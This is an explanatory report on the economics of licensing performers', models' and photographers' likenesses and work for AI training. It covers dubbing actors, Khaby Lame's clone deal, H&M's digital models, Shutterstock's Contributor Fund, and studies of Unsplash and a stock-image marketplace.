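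An example with invented numbers shows why actors sign terms that hurt all of them. A streaming service hires 300 dubbing actors and pays each €10,000 a year. It wants to train a model that will cost each of them €30,000 in later work, and it needs recordings from any 100 of them. If one actor refuses while the others sign, she loses her €10,000 a year and the model still costs her €30,000. If she signs too, she loses only the €30,000. She is therefore better off signing unless exactly 99 others sign, because only then does her signature decide whether the model can be trained.

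If 201 actors refuse, the service has only 99 voices and cannot train the model. Each actor who refuses loses €10,000 for every year the dispute lasts, so she gains overall if it ends within three years. The 99 who signed do better, since they keep their jobs and the model isn't trained. Every actor would rather sign while enough others refuse, so a joint refusal needs a way to enforce it. SAG-AFTRA has a rule that members work only under union contracts. VDS, with fewer than 700 members, has no comparable power over German dubbing, and BFFS, with more than 4,300, was advising actors that the contract protected them.

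### Equity's campaign in Britain

The British performers' union Equity has tried a form of refusal that costs its members less. It is negotiating minimum terms for film and television with Pact, the trade body for most British production companies. 4RFV's *Nearly 1.5k Actors Send Open Letter To Pact On AI* (2025) reports that 1,472 performers signed a letter to Pact in June 2025 saying they would not accept a deal without key AI protections. That December, Equity asked its film and television members whether they would refuse digital scanning on set. Well-known actors including Adrian Lester urged them to vote yes (The Canary, 2025), and they overwhelmingly did. The ballot was indicative, meaning it only tested opinion, so Equity would need a formal ballot before it could call industrial action.

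A screen actor who refuses only to be scanned is still offering to act, so a producer who replaces her loses her performance. If a whole cast refuses, the producer can film without scans or recast everyone. The tactic suits screen actors because scanning is separate from filming. A voice actor cannot withhold her data this way because the recording she makes for the job is also the training material.

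After SAG-AFTRA reached its 2026 film and television deal, Equity called for the deal's AI standards to become the British benchmark (*Equity congratulates SAG-AFTRA and says AI standards must become UK benchmark*, The Canary, 2026). In October, Equity warned members about a video game casting that combined a buyout, AI training and a full assignment of rights to the publisher. Its *Urgent Information on Galaxy Video Game Casting* (2026) says that actors and agents who accept such terms weaken the industry's resistance to AI.

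### Limits of a joint refusal

A publisher that needs English dialogue can look for actors in many countries, so a refusal by British performers works only if enough performers elsewhere also refuse. German dubbing actors face less foreign competition because few people outside the German-speaking countries can do their work, but Netflix still found enough actors within that market.

Synthetic voices are a greater long-term threat to dubbing actors. Industry representatives told the Stuttgarter Zeitung (*Schafft KI Synchronsprecher ab?*, 2026) that AI was not yet ready to replace them but that this could change quickly. Once a model trained on other people's recordings can act a German scene well enough, actors will no longer be able to delay their replacement by refusing to supply more recordings. BFFS's bargaining position will also weaken then, because the union can ask for much more for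 training data while Netflix still needs it. A clause with no payment and a term of at least 50 years gives up that advantage early.

European competition law can treat self-employed people's joint prices as a cartel, and may also treat their joint refusal to supply a client as an illegal boycott. In 2022 the European Commission said it would not act against collective agreements between people who work alone and much larger clients. German copyright law also lets associations of performers negotiate joint pay rules, which is how BFFS reached its agreement with Netflix.

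A boycott is less clearly safe under competition law than a negotiation, so it could matter who organised the refusal. Reuters' *German voice actors boycott Netflix over AI training concerns* (2026) described a grassroots boycott, while heise online wrote that VDS had called for it. If each actor decided alone, a competition authority had no agreement to prohibit, but nothing stopped another actor from taking the part.

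## Khaby Lame and fashion models: selling a likeness

Netflix could recast *Lupin* because other German actors could read the same lines. A celebrity's face ought to be harder to replace. A buyer who wants one particular face has a poor next best option, so C is high in the bargaining formula. An unknown model competes with everyone who looks roughly like her and with AI-generated faces.

In January 2026 a Hong Kong company announced a deal worth up to $975 million for the business of Khaby Lame, the most-followed person on TikTok. The deal included the right to make an AI copy of him. In 2025 the Swedish clothing chain H&M began making digital copies of 30 fashion models.

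### What Lame agreed to sell

Lame, a Senegalese-Italian comedian, became famous in 2021 for wordless videos that mock needlessly complicated "life hacks". He has more than 160 million followers on TikTok. The buyer, Rich Sparkle Holdings, typesets, translates and prints financial documents and rents out desks in its Hong Kong office. It made $132,934 in profit in the year to September 2025, according to filing data from the US stock market regulator, the SEC (2026).

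On 9 January Rich Sparkle announced a plan to buy a controlling interest in Step Distinctive Limited, the company that manages Lame's brand, for between $900 million and $975 million. Kawa and Crowther reported for Sherwood News that Rich Sparkle would pay entirely in 75 million new shares, which works out at $12 to $13 a share. Lame owned 49 percent of Step Distinctive, so if its owners divided the shares in proportion, he would get 36.75 million, worth at most $478 million at the announced price.

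Rich Sparkle Holdings announced in *ANPA.US Closes Acquisition of TikTok Icon Khaby Lame's Core Company* (2026) that a Chinese livestream-shopping firm, Anhui Xiaoheiyang Network Technology, would have exclusive worldwide control of Lame's commercial activity for 36 months, including his TikTok shop, endorsements, advertisements and the AI copy. Lame had authorised the use of his face, his voice and a model of his behaviour, so the copy could present products in several languages and host live sales while he slept. The announcement gave no rule for deleting the copy after 36 months, whereas the American advertising contract requires producers to delete a replica once its permitted use ends.

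Rich Sparkle forecast that all this could generate more than $4 billion a year in sales (not profit). That is about $11 a year from each of the 360 million followers the company counted across all platforms, a total that must include many people twice. Scott Sutton, who runs the influencer-marketing company Later, told TheWrap that the forecast lacked "tangible existing revenue streams".

### Payment in shares

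Most of the shares' value would have come from Lame. Rich Sparkle had about 12 million shares in January, judging by its price and market value at the time, so the sellers would have held 75 million out of 87 million, or 86 percent. If Lame's business was worth $200 million and the printing company $10 million, and Rich Sparkle bought all of Step Distinctive, the sellers would have exchanged $200 million for 86 percent of $210 million, or about $181 million. In return for giving up $19 million, they would have received shares that they could sell on a stock exchange. The public could also have bought a stake in Lame's business, which Nichole, in *Why The World’s Biggest TikTok Star’s US$975 Million Business Deal*, described as a first for him.

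For a few days the market valued the deal far above its announced price. Rich Sparkle's shares reached $150, which would have made the 75 million promised shares worth $11.25 billion. By comparison, YouTube star MrBeast's company, Beast Industries, which includes a chocolate business and a television show, was valued at $5 billion.

### The deal at the end of 2026

Rich Sparkle announced on 11 January that it had completed the purchase. But on 31 March it told the SEC in a filing that completion still depended on an investigation of the business and on the stock exchange's approval.

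By April the share price had fallen to $8.52, several large brokers had restricted trading in the stock, and Lame had removed its ticker symbol from his social media profiles. TheWrap found no filing showing that the sellers had received their shares. Two people it interviewed thought the affair resembled a "pump and dump", in which insiders talk up a cheap stock and then sell it. One of them, Alicia Weaver of the media agency Mediassociates, doubted that Lame had knowingly taken part. Neither Lame nor Rich Sparkle responded to TheWrap, and Lame was still not commenting on the deal in June, according to Digiday's *The Rundown*.

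Rich Sparkle's shares closed at $1.26 on 19 November. MarketInOut's *Rich Sparkle Holdings Ltd* (2026) put the company's market value at $15.93 million, which implies about 12.6 million shares, only slightly more than in January. Unless that share count is out of date, Rich Sparkle never issued the 75 million shares, and Lame has most likely received nothing.

Even if Lame did receive 36.75 million shares, they would have been worth about $46 million on paper in November. Investors were trading about 157,000 of the company's shares a day, so selling all of his would have taken 234 trading days even if he had been the only seller. The people most likely to have made money are shareholders who sold in January. Someone who sold 1,000 shares at the peak received $150,000 for shares that were worth $1,260 by November.

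In July Lame became global brand ambassador for Holafly, which sells mobile data to travellers, according to IT Business Net's *The world’s most-followed TikTok creator, Khaby Lame, joins Holafly* (2026). Under the deal announced in January, the Chinese operator had exclusive rights to his endorsements. The operator could have arranged the Holafly job, but it seems more likely that the exclusive arrangement was not in force and that Lame was selling endorsements in the ordinary way.

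Edward Klaris, a lawyer who advises on intellectual property, told TheWrap that creators with Lame's bargaining power should look for guaranteed minimum payments. A guarantee matters especially in an exclusive deal. A creator who can earn $5 million a year from endorsements gives up $15 million by granting an operator exclusive control for three years. With only a 5 percent royalty on sales, the creator doesn't break even until the operator sells $300 million of goods. With a $15 million guarantee, the operator bears the risk that nobody wants to buy from a copy of the creator.

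### Demand for a celebrity's copy

No one is known to have paid the headline figure of $975 million, so it can't show that fame raises the price of a likeness. There is also little evidence that other celebrity copies earn much. Vicky Waldrip, a TikTok personality, released a clone in 2025 that fans could call or message, but her spokesperson told Digiday that it had since been discontinued. Paris Hilton has had a digital twin since 2024, and the television host Andy Cohen has an avatar on the streaming service Peacock, but that doesn't show how much either copy earns. Aleksei Poliakov, an influencer-marketing strategist, expects clones to remain a specialist tool for the next year or two, with uses such as campaigns in several languages.

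Lame should be one of the easier celebrities to copy. He doesn't talk in his videos and the public knows little about him as a person, as Eric Wei, co-founder of the creator-finance company Karat, pointed out, according to TechRound's *Why Are So Many Mega Influencers Creating AI Clones To Replace Them?* The same traits make him easier for other comedians to imitate. The right of publicity protects his face but would hardly stop someone else from silently mocking life hacks. Viewers who come for the joke will accept another face, but those who come for Lame may lose interest when they learn that he didn't perform in the video.

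Some people also copy celebrities without paying them. In June 2026 the influencer Tana Mongeau noticed that a character in a promotional video by the voice company Miso Labs sounded like her. One of the company's founders had written that it could clone any voice from ten seconds of audio. Frank Poe, a lawyer who represents creators, told Digiday that proving how a company trained its model is very difficult and requires litigation. The price a celebrity can charge for her likeness therefore depends partly on whether she can afford to sue.

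Cheap tools are bringing AI clones to people well beyond celebrities. YouTube announced that it would let creators clone themselves for its short videos. The essay *Your Face is a Franchise* predicts that if the supply of videos explodes while demand stays flat, every creator's share of the revenue will fall. Suppose ten creators make the same number of videos and split $1,000 in proportion to their output, so each earns $100. If nine of them double their output with clones, they earn about $105 each and the tenth earns about $53. If she then doubles her output with a clone too, all ten earn $100 again, but they have made twice as many videos and paid for ten clones. A famous creator may avoid some of this loss if viewers seek her out by name.

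### H&M's 30 models

H&M announced in March 2025 that it would make digital copies of 30 models that year, with their consent, and it published the first images in July. The models own the rights to their copies and can license them to other brands, including H&M's competitors. H&M said it would pay for each use much as it pays for ordinary pictures, at rates agreed with the models' agents, but it did not announce the rates.

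These models kept more control than Lame did. He had agreed to give one operator exclusive rights to his copy, his endorsements and his shop for three years, while they can take their copies elsewhere. Their buyer was also solvent and used to paying models in cash. This counts against the claim that fame determines the terms, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the 30, such as Mathilda Gvarliani, already had successful careers, and H&M chose them for a project it knew the press would examine closely.

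H&M could have generated invented faces without asking anyone. It probably gave real models good terms because getting their consent headed off some of the criticism. Levi's had met a hostile response in 2023 when it announced a test of AI-generated models. In the bargaining formula, avoiding such a response raises C even if shoppers have never heard of the model. But that value may fade as digital models become ordinary, and later models could get worse offers than the first 30.

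Owning a copy also mainly helps the models whom brands choose to copy. A model can attend one shoot a day, so 100 brands shooting on the same day need 100 models. Ten models with popular copies could fill all 100 campaigns, and the other 90 would lose the work even though nobody had used their likenesses. Ownership is worth less if the copy runs only on its maker's software, because the model would then have to go back to that company before using the copy for another brand.

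### Photographers, stylists and make-up artists

The model is the only person on the set whose likeness the brand needs. In another example with invented numbers, a one-day shoot costs $9,000. The model earns $2,000, and the other $7,000 pays for the photographer, the stylist, the make-up artist, their assistants and the studio. The brand can produce the same pictures from her digital copy for $1,000 in software and editing, so it would pay up to $8,000 for permission to use the copy. She would lose the $2,000 job, so if the two sides split the gain evenly, her price is 2,000 + 0.5 × (8,000 − 2,000), or $5,000.

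The model is $3,000 better off and doesn't have to travel. The brand also gains $3,000, because it spends $6,000 instead of $9,000. Both gains come from the $7,000 that used to pay for the crew and the studio. The crew and the studio had no part in the negotiation and no likeness to withhold. A fair deal for the model can therefore put her colleagues out of work, and a law that protects her consent doesn't prevent this. The Model Alliance, a New York group that campaigns for fashion workers, raised this concern about make-up artists, hair stylists and others when H&M announced its plan.

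The online fashion retailer Zalando told Reuters in May 2025 that AI had produced about 70 percent of its editorial campaign images in the last quarter of 2024. It said that AI had cut image production costs by 90 percent, and that production now took three or four days instead of six to eight weeks. Zalando may never have commissioned some of these images at the old price, so the figures don't measure lost jobs. But a 90 percent saving on the shoot in the example would leave $900 for everything, which is less than half of the model's old fee and leaves no room for the $5,000 price.

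Someone still has to photograph the model from many angles to make the copy, choose the clothes and correct the results. But H&M can spread that work over many campaigns, whereas a make-up artist used to earn a fee for each one.

### New York's law on models' replicas

New York's Fashion Workers Act, in force since June 2025, regulates both the agencies that represent models and the brands that hire them. Anyone who wants to create or use a model's digital replica must first get the model's clear written consent, which must set out the scope, purpose and duration of the use and the rate of pay. An agency must get this consent separately from its contract to represent the model, so it can't include the right to replicate her in its standard terms. The act excludes routine edits such as colour correction and minor retouching.

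A consent form would contain all four terms if it let a brand use a model's replica in online pictures of its spring collection, for $300 a picture, until the end of August, but not if it simply allowed "all uses, now and in future". Unlike California's AB 2602, the act also protects models whose lawyer or union negotiates for them.

The New York act requires a rate of pay but sets no minimum, so a model can validly agree to $5 a picture. It also doesn't require a brand to hire a model who refuses. SAG-AFTRA's film contract protects actors with little bargaining power much better because it fixes a day rate for replicas.

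A model can complain to the state's labour department, which can impose a fine of up to $3,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. She can also sue for her losses and additional damages. In the example, a brand that used the replica without permission would save $8,000 on a single shoot, so a $3,000 fine alone would not deter it. A lawsuit is the more serious threat, particularly because the brand may have to pay her legal costs. But she has to discover the use first and be willing to sue a client, or the agency that finds her work.

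### Invented faces

The act applies only to replicas of real models. A brand that invents a face needs no consent and owes no model a fee. In August 2025 American *Vogue* carried an advertisement for the clothing company Guess with an AI-generated model, so invented faces are already used in the part of the industry where the best-known models work.

If an invented face costs the brand $200 to design, on top of the same $1,000 for software and editing, C in the example falls from $8,000 to $200. The brand won't hold the shoot either way, so the model has no job to protect. L is therefore zero, and an even split gives her $100. This is the strongest evidence for the claim about unknown models. Her legal right to refuse hasn't changed, but the brand has little reason to ask her.

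Since June 2026 New York has also required advertisers to disclose synthetic performers. If shoppers dislike invented models, the label gives brands a reason to pay for a digital copy of a real person, although shoppers who object to AI pictures may dislike a labelled copy just as much. A celebrity has more protection because an invented face can't give a brand her reputation, but she has little advantage when the brand only needs someone to wear a coat.

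## Shutterstock: paying photographers for training data

A fashion photographer who loses a shoot to a model's digital copy has no likeness to license, but she may have thousands of earlier pictures to license. Shutterstock, one of the largest sellers of stock images, pays photographers, illustrators and other contributors a royalty when a customer downloads one of their images. Since 2021 it has also licensed sets of their images to companies that train AI models and passed on part of the money through its Contributor Fund.

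A model trained on millions of pictures mostly learns what they have in common, such as how light falls on a face or how photographers frame a plate of food. As with narrators' recordings, one person's work adds little to the model, so individual contributors cannot easily bargain over the price.

### What Shutterstock sells to AI developers

Shutterstock (2024) describes its datasets as collections of photographs, illustrations, videos, 3D models and music, usually on a theme such as food or vehicles. Developers use them to build visual search, self-driving cars, content moderation and image generators, and also get the keywords and descriptions that contributors wrote, and sometimes the age, gender and ethnicity of the people in the pictures, though not their names. The licence covers training only, so a developer can't put a picture in an advertisement. Shutterstock leaves some premium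 collections out of the datasets.

Shutterstock licensed contributors' pictures as training data under a clause in its existing terms that lets it develop new features and products, without asking for separate permission. It announced the datasets in July 2021 and a partnership with OpenAI in October 2022, but contributors could not opt out until January 2023. Opting out covers only future datasets, so developers keep the pictures they have already bought. Unless a contributor opts out, every picture Shutterstock accepts for its ordinary marketplace also becomes available for data licensing. Since June 2023 it has also accepted some pictures for data licensing alone.

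Shutterstock (2023) reported that only about 1 percent of contributors had opted out by November 2023. The other 99 percent didn't necessarily like the arrangement, since contributors are included by default and some may never have heard of it. A photographer who opts out also gives up her payments and gains very little, because a model can learn nearly the same things from other people's pictures.

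The people in the photographs have even less say. Shutterstock describes payments only to contributors, so a model who signed a release for a picture gets nothing from the fund unless the photographer shares the money.

### How the Contributor Fund divides the money

Contributors receive an average of 20 percent of what Shutterstock earns from data licences. Each contributor's share depends on how much of their content and metadata is in the datasets that customers buy. Suppose a developer pays $1 million for a dataset of 10 million similar pictures. Contributors get $200,000 between them, or 2 cents a picture, and Shutterstock keeps $800,000 before costs. A photographer with 500 pictures in the dataset earns $10. Another with 5,000 pictures on the site but none in the dataset earns nothing. Because payment depends on volume, a quick snapshot earns about as much as a picture that took a day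 to light.

The fund pays contributors a royalty, but they cannot check how many of their pictures it covers. Shutterstock keeps an internal database of every item in every dataset, but it doesn't show contributors which of their pictures it sold, and their earnings page gives only a single amount. That amount can also include royalties from images that customers generated with the AI tools on Shutterstock's site, because both kinds of income go into the same fund. Shutterstock pays contributors when the fund has accumulated enough money, which happens every three to six months according to *What are Shutterstock datasets / data deals?*, a help page from TurboSquid, a 3D-model marketplace that Shutterstock owns.

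### Payouts from Shutterstock, Adobe and Getty

In 2023 the stock photographer Robert Kneschke asked 58 other photographers what the fund had paid them. PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* reports an average of $0.0078 and a median of $0.0069 per image in their portfolios. At the median rate, the median portfolio of 2,112 images earned about $15. One photographer received the highest rate, $0.0378 per image, perhaps because an unusually large part of that portfolio was in the datasets. That came to about $56 for 1,480 images.

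Kneschke multiplied the median rate by the 615 million images in Shutterstock's library and estimated a total payout of $4.24 million. The estimate is rough because the 58 photographers who answered a colleague's questions may not be typical, and the average rate would give $4.8 million. If Shutterstock was already paying 20 percent of sales, a $4.24 million payout would imply about $21 million in sales.

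Victoria Sergeeva, a professional contributor in Turkey with 16,960 items on Shutterstock, received $5.35 from the fund in October 2025, or about 0.03 cents an item. She would have received $117 at the 2023 median rate. She says the $5.35 is the only AI-related payment she has had from the company. The payment may have been small because developers bought few of her pictures, and one person's account can't show that payments fell for everyone.

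Adobe, which also sells stock images, pays contributors an annual bonus for using their work to train Firefly, its image generator. Sergeeva received $286.70 in September 2025, about 54 times her payment from Shutterstock. She did not give the size of her Adobe portfolio, so the two companies' payments per picture cannot be compared. But the bonus weakens any claim that meaningful payments for training are impractical.

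Even Adobe's bonus is small compared with ordinary sales. Emmanuel Lavigne, a Canadian with about 16,800 items, has earned about 83,000 Canadian dollars across ten platforms since 2018, or roughly 10,000 a year. A bonus like Sergeeva's would add about 4 percent to that, and a payment like hers from Shutterstock would add less than 0.1 percent.

Getty Images, Shutterstock's main rival, also trained an image generator on its own library and promised contributors a share of the revenue. That share is hard to compare with Adobe's bonus without reported payments. What each contributor receives also depends on how the company divides the money. Suppose two photographers share a pool of $1,000. One has 1,000 pictures that account for 80 percent of the pair's sales, and the other has 9,000 pictures that seldom sell. If the company divides the pool by volume, the first photographer gets $100. If it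 divides half by volume and half by sales, she gets $450.

### Shutterstock's data revenue

Shutterstock (2026) reports data licensing together with other sales in a line called "Data, Distribution, and Services". In 2025 the line brought in $203.3 million, about a fifth of the company's revenue, but it had begun to shrink by the last quarter. The table gives revenue in millions of dollars and the change from a year earlier.

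| Period | Data, Distribution, and Services | Content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full year 2025 | 203.3 (+16%) | 786.7 (+4%) | 989.9 (+6%) |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 30.7 (−19%) | 189.6 (−11%) | 220.2 (−12%) |
| First quarter 2026 | 21.0 (−47%) | 178.1 (−12%) | 199.2 (−18%) |
| Second quarter 2026 | 56.1 (−16%) | 165.7 (−17%) | 221.8 (−17%) |

If all of the line's revenue had come from data licences, contributors' 20 percent would have been $40.7 million in 2025, less than the $46.5 million that Shutterstock paid its shareholders in dividends. Spread evenly over 615 million images, $40.7 million would have been 6.6 cents an image, or about $1,100 for a portfolio the size of Sergeeva's. The true amount must be lower, because the line includes other business and the datasets include more than images. Outsiders can't tell how much lower, because the results do not list data licences separately.

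Shutterstock's growth in 2025 hid a decline in its older business. Data sales added about $28 million, roughly half of that growth. The other half came from Content, mainly because Shutterstock owned Envato, another marketplace for creative work, for all of 2025 but less than half of 2024. If we count Envato's customers in both years, subscribers fell from 1,088,000 to 1,032,000 and the revenue from them fell by 5 percent.

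Shutterstock's data revenue fell to $77.1 million in the first two quarters of 2026, from $106.9 million a year earlier. Shutterstock (2026) attributed part of the first-quarter drop to the timing of data deals, since it records the revenue when it delivers the data. Timing can explain one bad quarter, and the Shutterstock (2026) results for the second quarter were better, but they did not make up the difference. Content revenue fell by about 15 percent. So far, data licensing seems to have slowed Shutterstock's decline for a while.

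Licensing could also have made the decline worse, if developers used the pictures to build generators that took Shutterstock's customers. The accounts can't show whether it did, because nobody knows how good those generators would have been without Shutterstock's library. If developers could have found enough pictures elsewhere, Shutterstock had little to lose by selling. The voice actor Victoria Lynn Carroll used the same reasoning, licensing her clone because AI voices were already in use.

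Contributors share much more fully in the losses on ordinary sales than in the gains from data. Customers downloaded 104.1 million paid items in the first quarter of 2026, 14 percent fewer than a year earlier. A photographer earning $100 a month whose downloads fell by the same proportion would lose $14 a month, almost as much as the median portfolio in Kneschke's survey earned from a whole payout. The accounts don't show how much of the fall is due to AI, but sales records from a marketplace that admitted AI images can help answer that question.

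### Contributors' complaints about the Getty merger

In January 2025 Getty and Shutterstock announced a merger that would have created a $3.7 billion company. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated, and some contributors wrote to it about their position. The CMA's *Contributor responses to the Interim Report* (2026) contains their letters, including Sergeeva's and Lavigne's. The writers opposed the merger or wanted conditions on it. Several made the same points in very similar words, so the letters are weaker evidence that the complaints are widespread than their number suggests.

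Many contributors wrote about a royalty cut in June 2020. D.R., a contributor in Portugal with about 30,000 items, said their minimum earnings per download fell from $0.38 to $0.10. Since then contributors have earned between 15 and 40 percent of the price, depending on how much they sell, and everyone returns to the lowest level each January. Uladzimir, who works in Poland, recalled getting about five days' notice and no consultation. Shutterstock's *Contributor Earnings Structure FAQ* explains the change as a response to the global market and a way to reward performance.

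The same FAQ shows how the percentages work. A customer who pays $49 a month for ten images pays $4.90 for each, so a contributor at the lowest level earns about 74 cents from a download and one at the highest level earns $1.96. The calculation assumes the customer uses the whole allowance. If she downloads only four images, all from contributors at the lowest level, they get a total of $2.94 and Shutterstock keeps $46.06. Larger subscriptions cost less per image, which is probably how a royalty can fall to 10 cents.

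Contributors also objected to a term that requires Shutterstock's written consent before they can sue one of its customers over the use of a picture. If an AI developer used a dataset for something other than training, a photographer could sue only with the permission of Shutterstock, which might prefer to keep the developer as a client. The term has a commercial purpose, because buyers pay partly for the assurance that thousands of photographers won't sue. Contributors receive a share of that price, but they can't enforce the limits of the licence themselves.

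Shutterstock pays contributors for AI training through the fund and has offered an opt-out since 2023, although a few writers have said that contributors receive no payment or can't opt out. Their complaints that the first sales came before the opt-out and that nobody outside the company can check the payments are better founded.

Contributors can sell elsewhere. Lavigne uses ten platforms at once, so he doesn't have to choose between Getty and Shutterstock. But he and others complain that no other platform reaches as many buyers. The two companies also own several of the alternatives. Shutterstock bought TurboSquid, Pond5 and Envato between 2021 and 2024, and Getty owns iStock and Unsplash. One Pond5 contributor wrote that royalties took "a significant hit" after the purchase. The photographer who writes the blog Brutally Honest Microstock describes his sales at smaller general agencies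 as "occasional beer money" and has moved towards specialists in book covers and aerial pictures.

The CMA decided in May 2026 that the merger would harm competition in news, sport and entertainment pictures in Britain, but not in stock images worldwide, according to its *Summary of Final Report* (2026). It would allow the deal if Shutterstock sold its editorial business. The CMA's *Getty abandons Shutterstock merger plans* (2026) says stock images raised no concern because Getty and Shutterstock were likely to face growing competition from AI companies that sell no ready-made pictures, as well as from Adobe and the design company Canva.

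This reasoning concerns the companies' customers. An advertiser who dislikes Shutterstock's prices can generate a picture instead, but a photographer who dislikes its royalties cannot sell her work to an image generator's users. The regulator saw image generators as reassuring for buyers, but they make contributors' position worse because they lower what any agency can charge for their pictures.

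Getty called off the merger on 30 June because of the condition, and Shutterstock's shares fell about 29 percent to $9.95 (Singh, 2026, *Getty Images scraps $3.7 billion merger with Shutterstock over UK scrutiny*). The CMA closed the case a week later. Contributors still have two large buyers that have to compete for their work, which Brutally Honest Microstock calls "mildly positive". Neither company has raised royalties as a result, and one analyst told Singh that the outlook for each looked even harder without the merger.

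### Photographers who withheld pictures from Unsplash

Economists have studied photographers' reactions on Unsplash, a site where people share pictures that anyone can use for free, including commercially. In August 2020, before Getty bought it, Unsplash released 25,000 nature pictures for uses that included training commercial AI. It did not pay the photographers or let them opt out. They could only delete their pictures or close their accounts.

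*AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compares 8,298 contributors who had at least one picture in the dataset with 3,754 whose pictures met the same criteria but were not selected. Unsplash took the first 25,000 eligible pictures its database returned, in no deliberate order, so the selection was largely random. The paper uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Anything that discouraged both groups equally, such as a general loss of interest in the site, should then cancel out.

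Contributors whose pictures were in the dataset had uploaded an average of 2.9 pictures a month before its release. Afterward, their uploads fell by about one picture a month more than the comparison group's, a drop of 37 percent. Most of the refusal took the form of uploading less, and very few contributors left altogether. By May 2023, about 4.5 percent of those in the dataset had no pictures left on the site, against about 3.8 percent of the comparison group.

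Contributors with more at stake reacted more strongly. Uploads fell by 22 percent among contributors with one picture in the dataset and by 45 percent among those with several. Contributors with professional equipment cut their uploads by about 1.2 pictures a month, compared with 0.7 for the others. The gap was even wider between contributors who advertised themselves as available for hire and those who did not. The overall effect grew from 34 percent to 49 percent after August 2022, when the image generator Stable Diffusion became public. This pattern fits a fear of losing work to AI, although the researchers did not ask the photographers for their reasons.

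The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because contributors in the dataset had uploaded much more than the others to begin with. If everyone had cut their uploads by 40 percent, the busier group's monthly uploads would have fallen by more pictures, and the estimate could wrongly include that difference as a reaction to AI. A model of proportional changes gave broadly similar results, although the most prolific contributors strongly affected them. Among 1,084 contributors who used Instagram, those in the dataset posted less on Unsplash but not on Instagram, so they had not simply lost interest in photography.

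Rights under the Unsplash licence continue even after a photographer deletes a picture, according to an earlier version of the study, Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues' *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (2024). Photographers who uploaded less could therefore withhold only their future pictures, which matters to a developer only if it needs new ones. In the theoretical model by Luo and colleagues, by contrast, a creator could put pressure on a platform because she took her training data with her when she left.

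Losing one picture a month from each of 8,298 people over nearly three years adds up to about 300,000 pictures, while the library grew by about three million. That loss is noticeable but would not force Unsplash to pay. Peukert and colleagues estimate that releasing the whole library would have cut the flow of new pictures by 39 percent. Such a loss would give photographers real bargaining power, though the estimate assumes that everyone would react like the people in the original dataset. Photographers' departure can also affect quality. The release made new pictures about 4 percent less varied over three years, according to *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, an article from the Spanish business school Esade.

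Instead of leaving, some photographers joined Unsplash+, a later paid service that shares money with contributors and forbids AI training. Contributors in the dataset were three times as likely to join as those outside it. Some of that difference may reflect their earlier success on the site, since Unsplash chooses whom to admit.

Unsplash contributors also lost no royalties by uploading less, because they had been giving their pictures away. A Shutterstock contributor who stops uploading loses royalties from future downloads, so she would probably withhold fewer pictures. She can instead opt out of training and keep selling to ordinary customers, a choice Netflix did not offer its German dubbing actors.

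## A stock-image marketplace after AI images were admitted

In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) study one of the largest stock-image platforms, which admitted AI images for some subjects and not for others. Researchers need this difference to measure how much AI competition hurts photographers. The study looks for *crowding out*, a fall in the production or sales of human-made images caused by the entry of AI-made ones.

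Photographers on this platform kept uploading pictures without agreeing to anything new, and buyers began to see AI images next to their work in the search results.

### Two sets of rules on one platform

The platform offers almost half a billion images and videos to subscribers. It charges the same price for a picture whether the seller hired a model and travelled to a location or typed a prompt. The seller receives 33 percent of the net price. If a subscriber pays $30 a month for ten images, the seller of each image she uses gets about $1.

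In December 2022 the platform announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labelled them. It can suspend a seller who hides the use of AI and remove all of that seller's images. It did not allow AI in images that show real brands or serve as news pictures, largely because of copyright concerns.

Goldberg and Lam do not name the platform, but its rules resemble those of Adobe Stock. Adobe (2022) announced on 5 December that it had begun accepting AI illustrations, which are labelled for customers. It still bars AI content from its editorial collection.

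The researchers treated each search keyword as a separate market. They collected 1,841 keywords, covering about 3.3 million images by 62,000 sellers. The platform did not allow AI images for 395 of these keywords, which were brands such as Starbucks. It allowed them for the rest, which were ordinary subjects such as "tennis ball".

Their method is difference-in-differences. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose sellers uploaded 40 tennis-ball pictures a month before the change and 70 a month after it, while uploads of Starbucks pictures fell from 50 to 45, or 10 percent, perhaps because of a platform-wide slump. Without AI, tennis-ball uploads would presumably have fallen by 10 percent too, to 36. The estimated effect of admitting AI images is the increase from 36 to 70, or 94 percent.

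The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without AI, and they did move similarly before December 2022. However, artists can work in both groups. If photographers switched from photographing tennis balls to photographing Starbucks cups, the comparison exaggerates the crowding out. If they left the platform, brand markets shrank too, and the comparison understates the crowding out.

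### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Goldberg presented a revised version of the study at Northwestern University in May 2026. Its abstract, in the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026), has new estimates but no explanation for the changes. The table compares them with the 2025 estimates for the period starting in the seventh month after the announcement. "Non-AI" refers to images made without generative AI.

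| Change after the platform admitted AI images | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| New non-AI images | −20% | −15% |
| Active artists | +88% | +47% |
| Active artists uploading non-AI images | −23% | −29% |
| Total sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of non-AI images | −32% | −28% |

The introduction to the 2025 version gives smaller increases, 78 percent for images and 39 percent for total sales, but these are coefficients from regressions on logarithms. A coefficient of 0.39 means that sales rose by 48 percent, because e^0.39 is about 1.48. The table uses the converted figures, on the assumption that the 2026 abstract does too.

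Both versions find that sales of non-AI images fell by roughly 30 percent. The growth in total sales is much less certain, partly because the researchers could see whether a buyer had ever bought an image but not when, or how many times. They assumed that any sale took place in the month the image was published. When they instead spread sales over the following months, using the delays observed in a smaller sample, the 2025 estimate of growth in total sales dropped from 48 to 13 percent. The estimated fall in non-AI sales hardly changed, at 34 percent.

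The estimated fall in non-AI uploads also depends on which brand markets serve as the comparison. It is 13 percent if the researchers give more weight to brand markets whose pictures look least like those in the ordinary market, and 30 percent if they match markets by their earlier size and sales.

Since the platform fixes prices, competition lowers photographers' chance of making a sale. Before AI images arrived, buyers bought about 24 percent of new pictures in ordinary markets. In the 2025 version, that chance fell by 5.6 percentage points for non-AI images, to about 18 percent. If a picture earns $1 when it sells, its average earnings drop from 24 cents to 18. A photographer who spends 20 cents making each picture would now lose money, while someone who generates pictures for 2 cents each would still make a profit.

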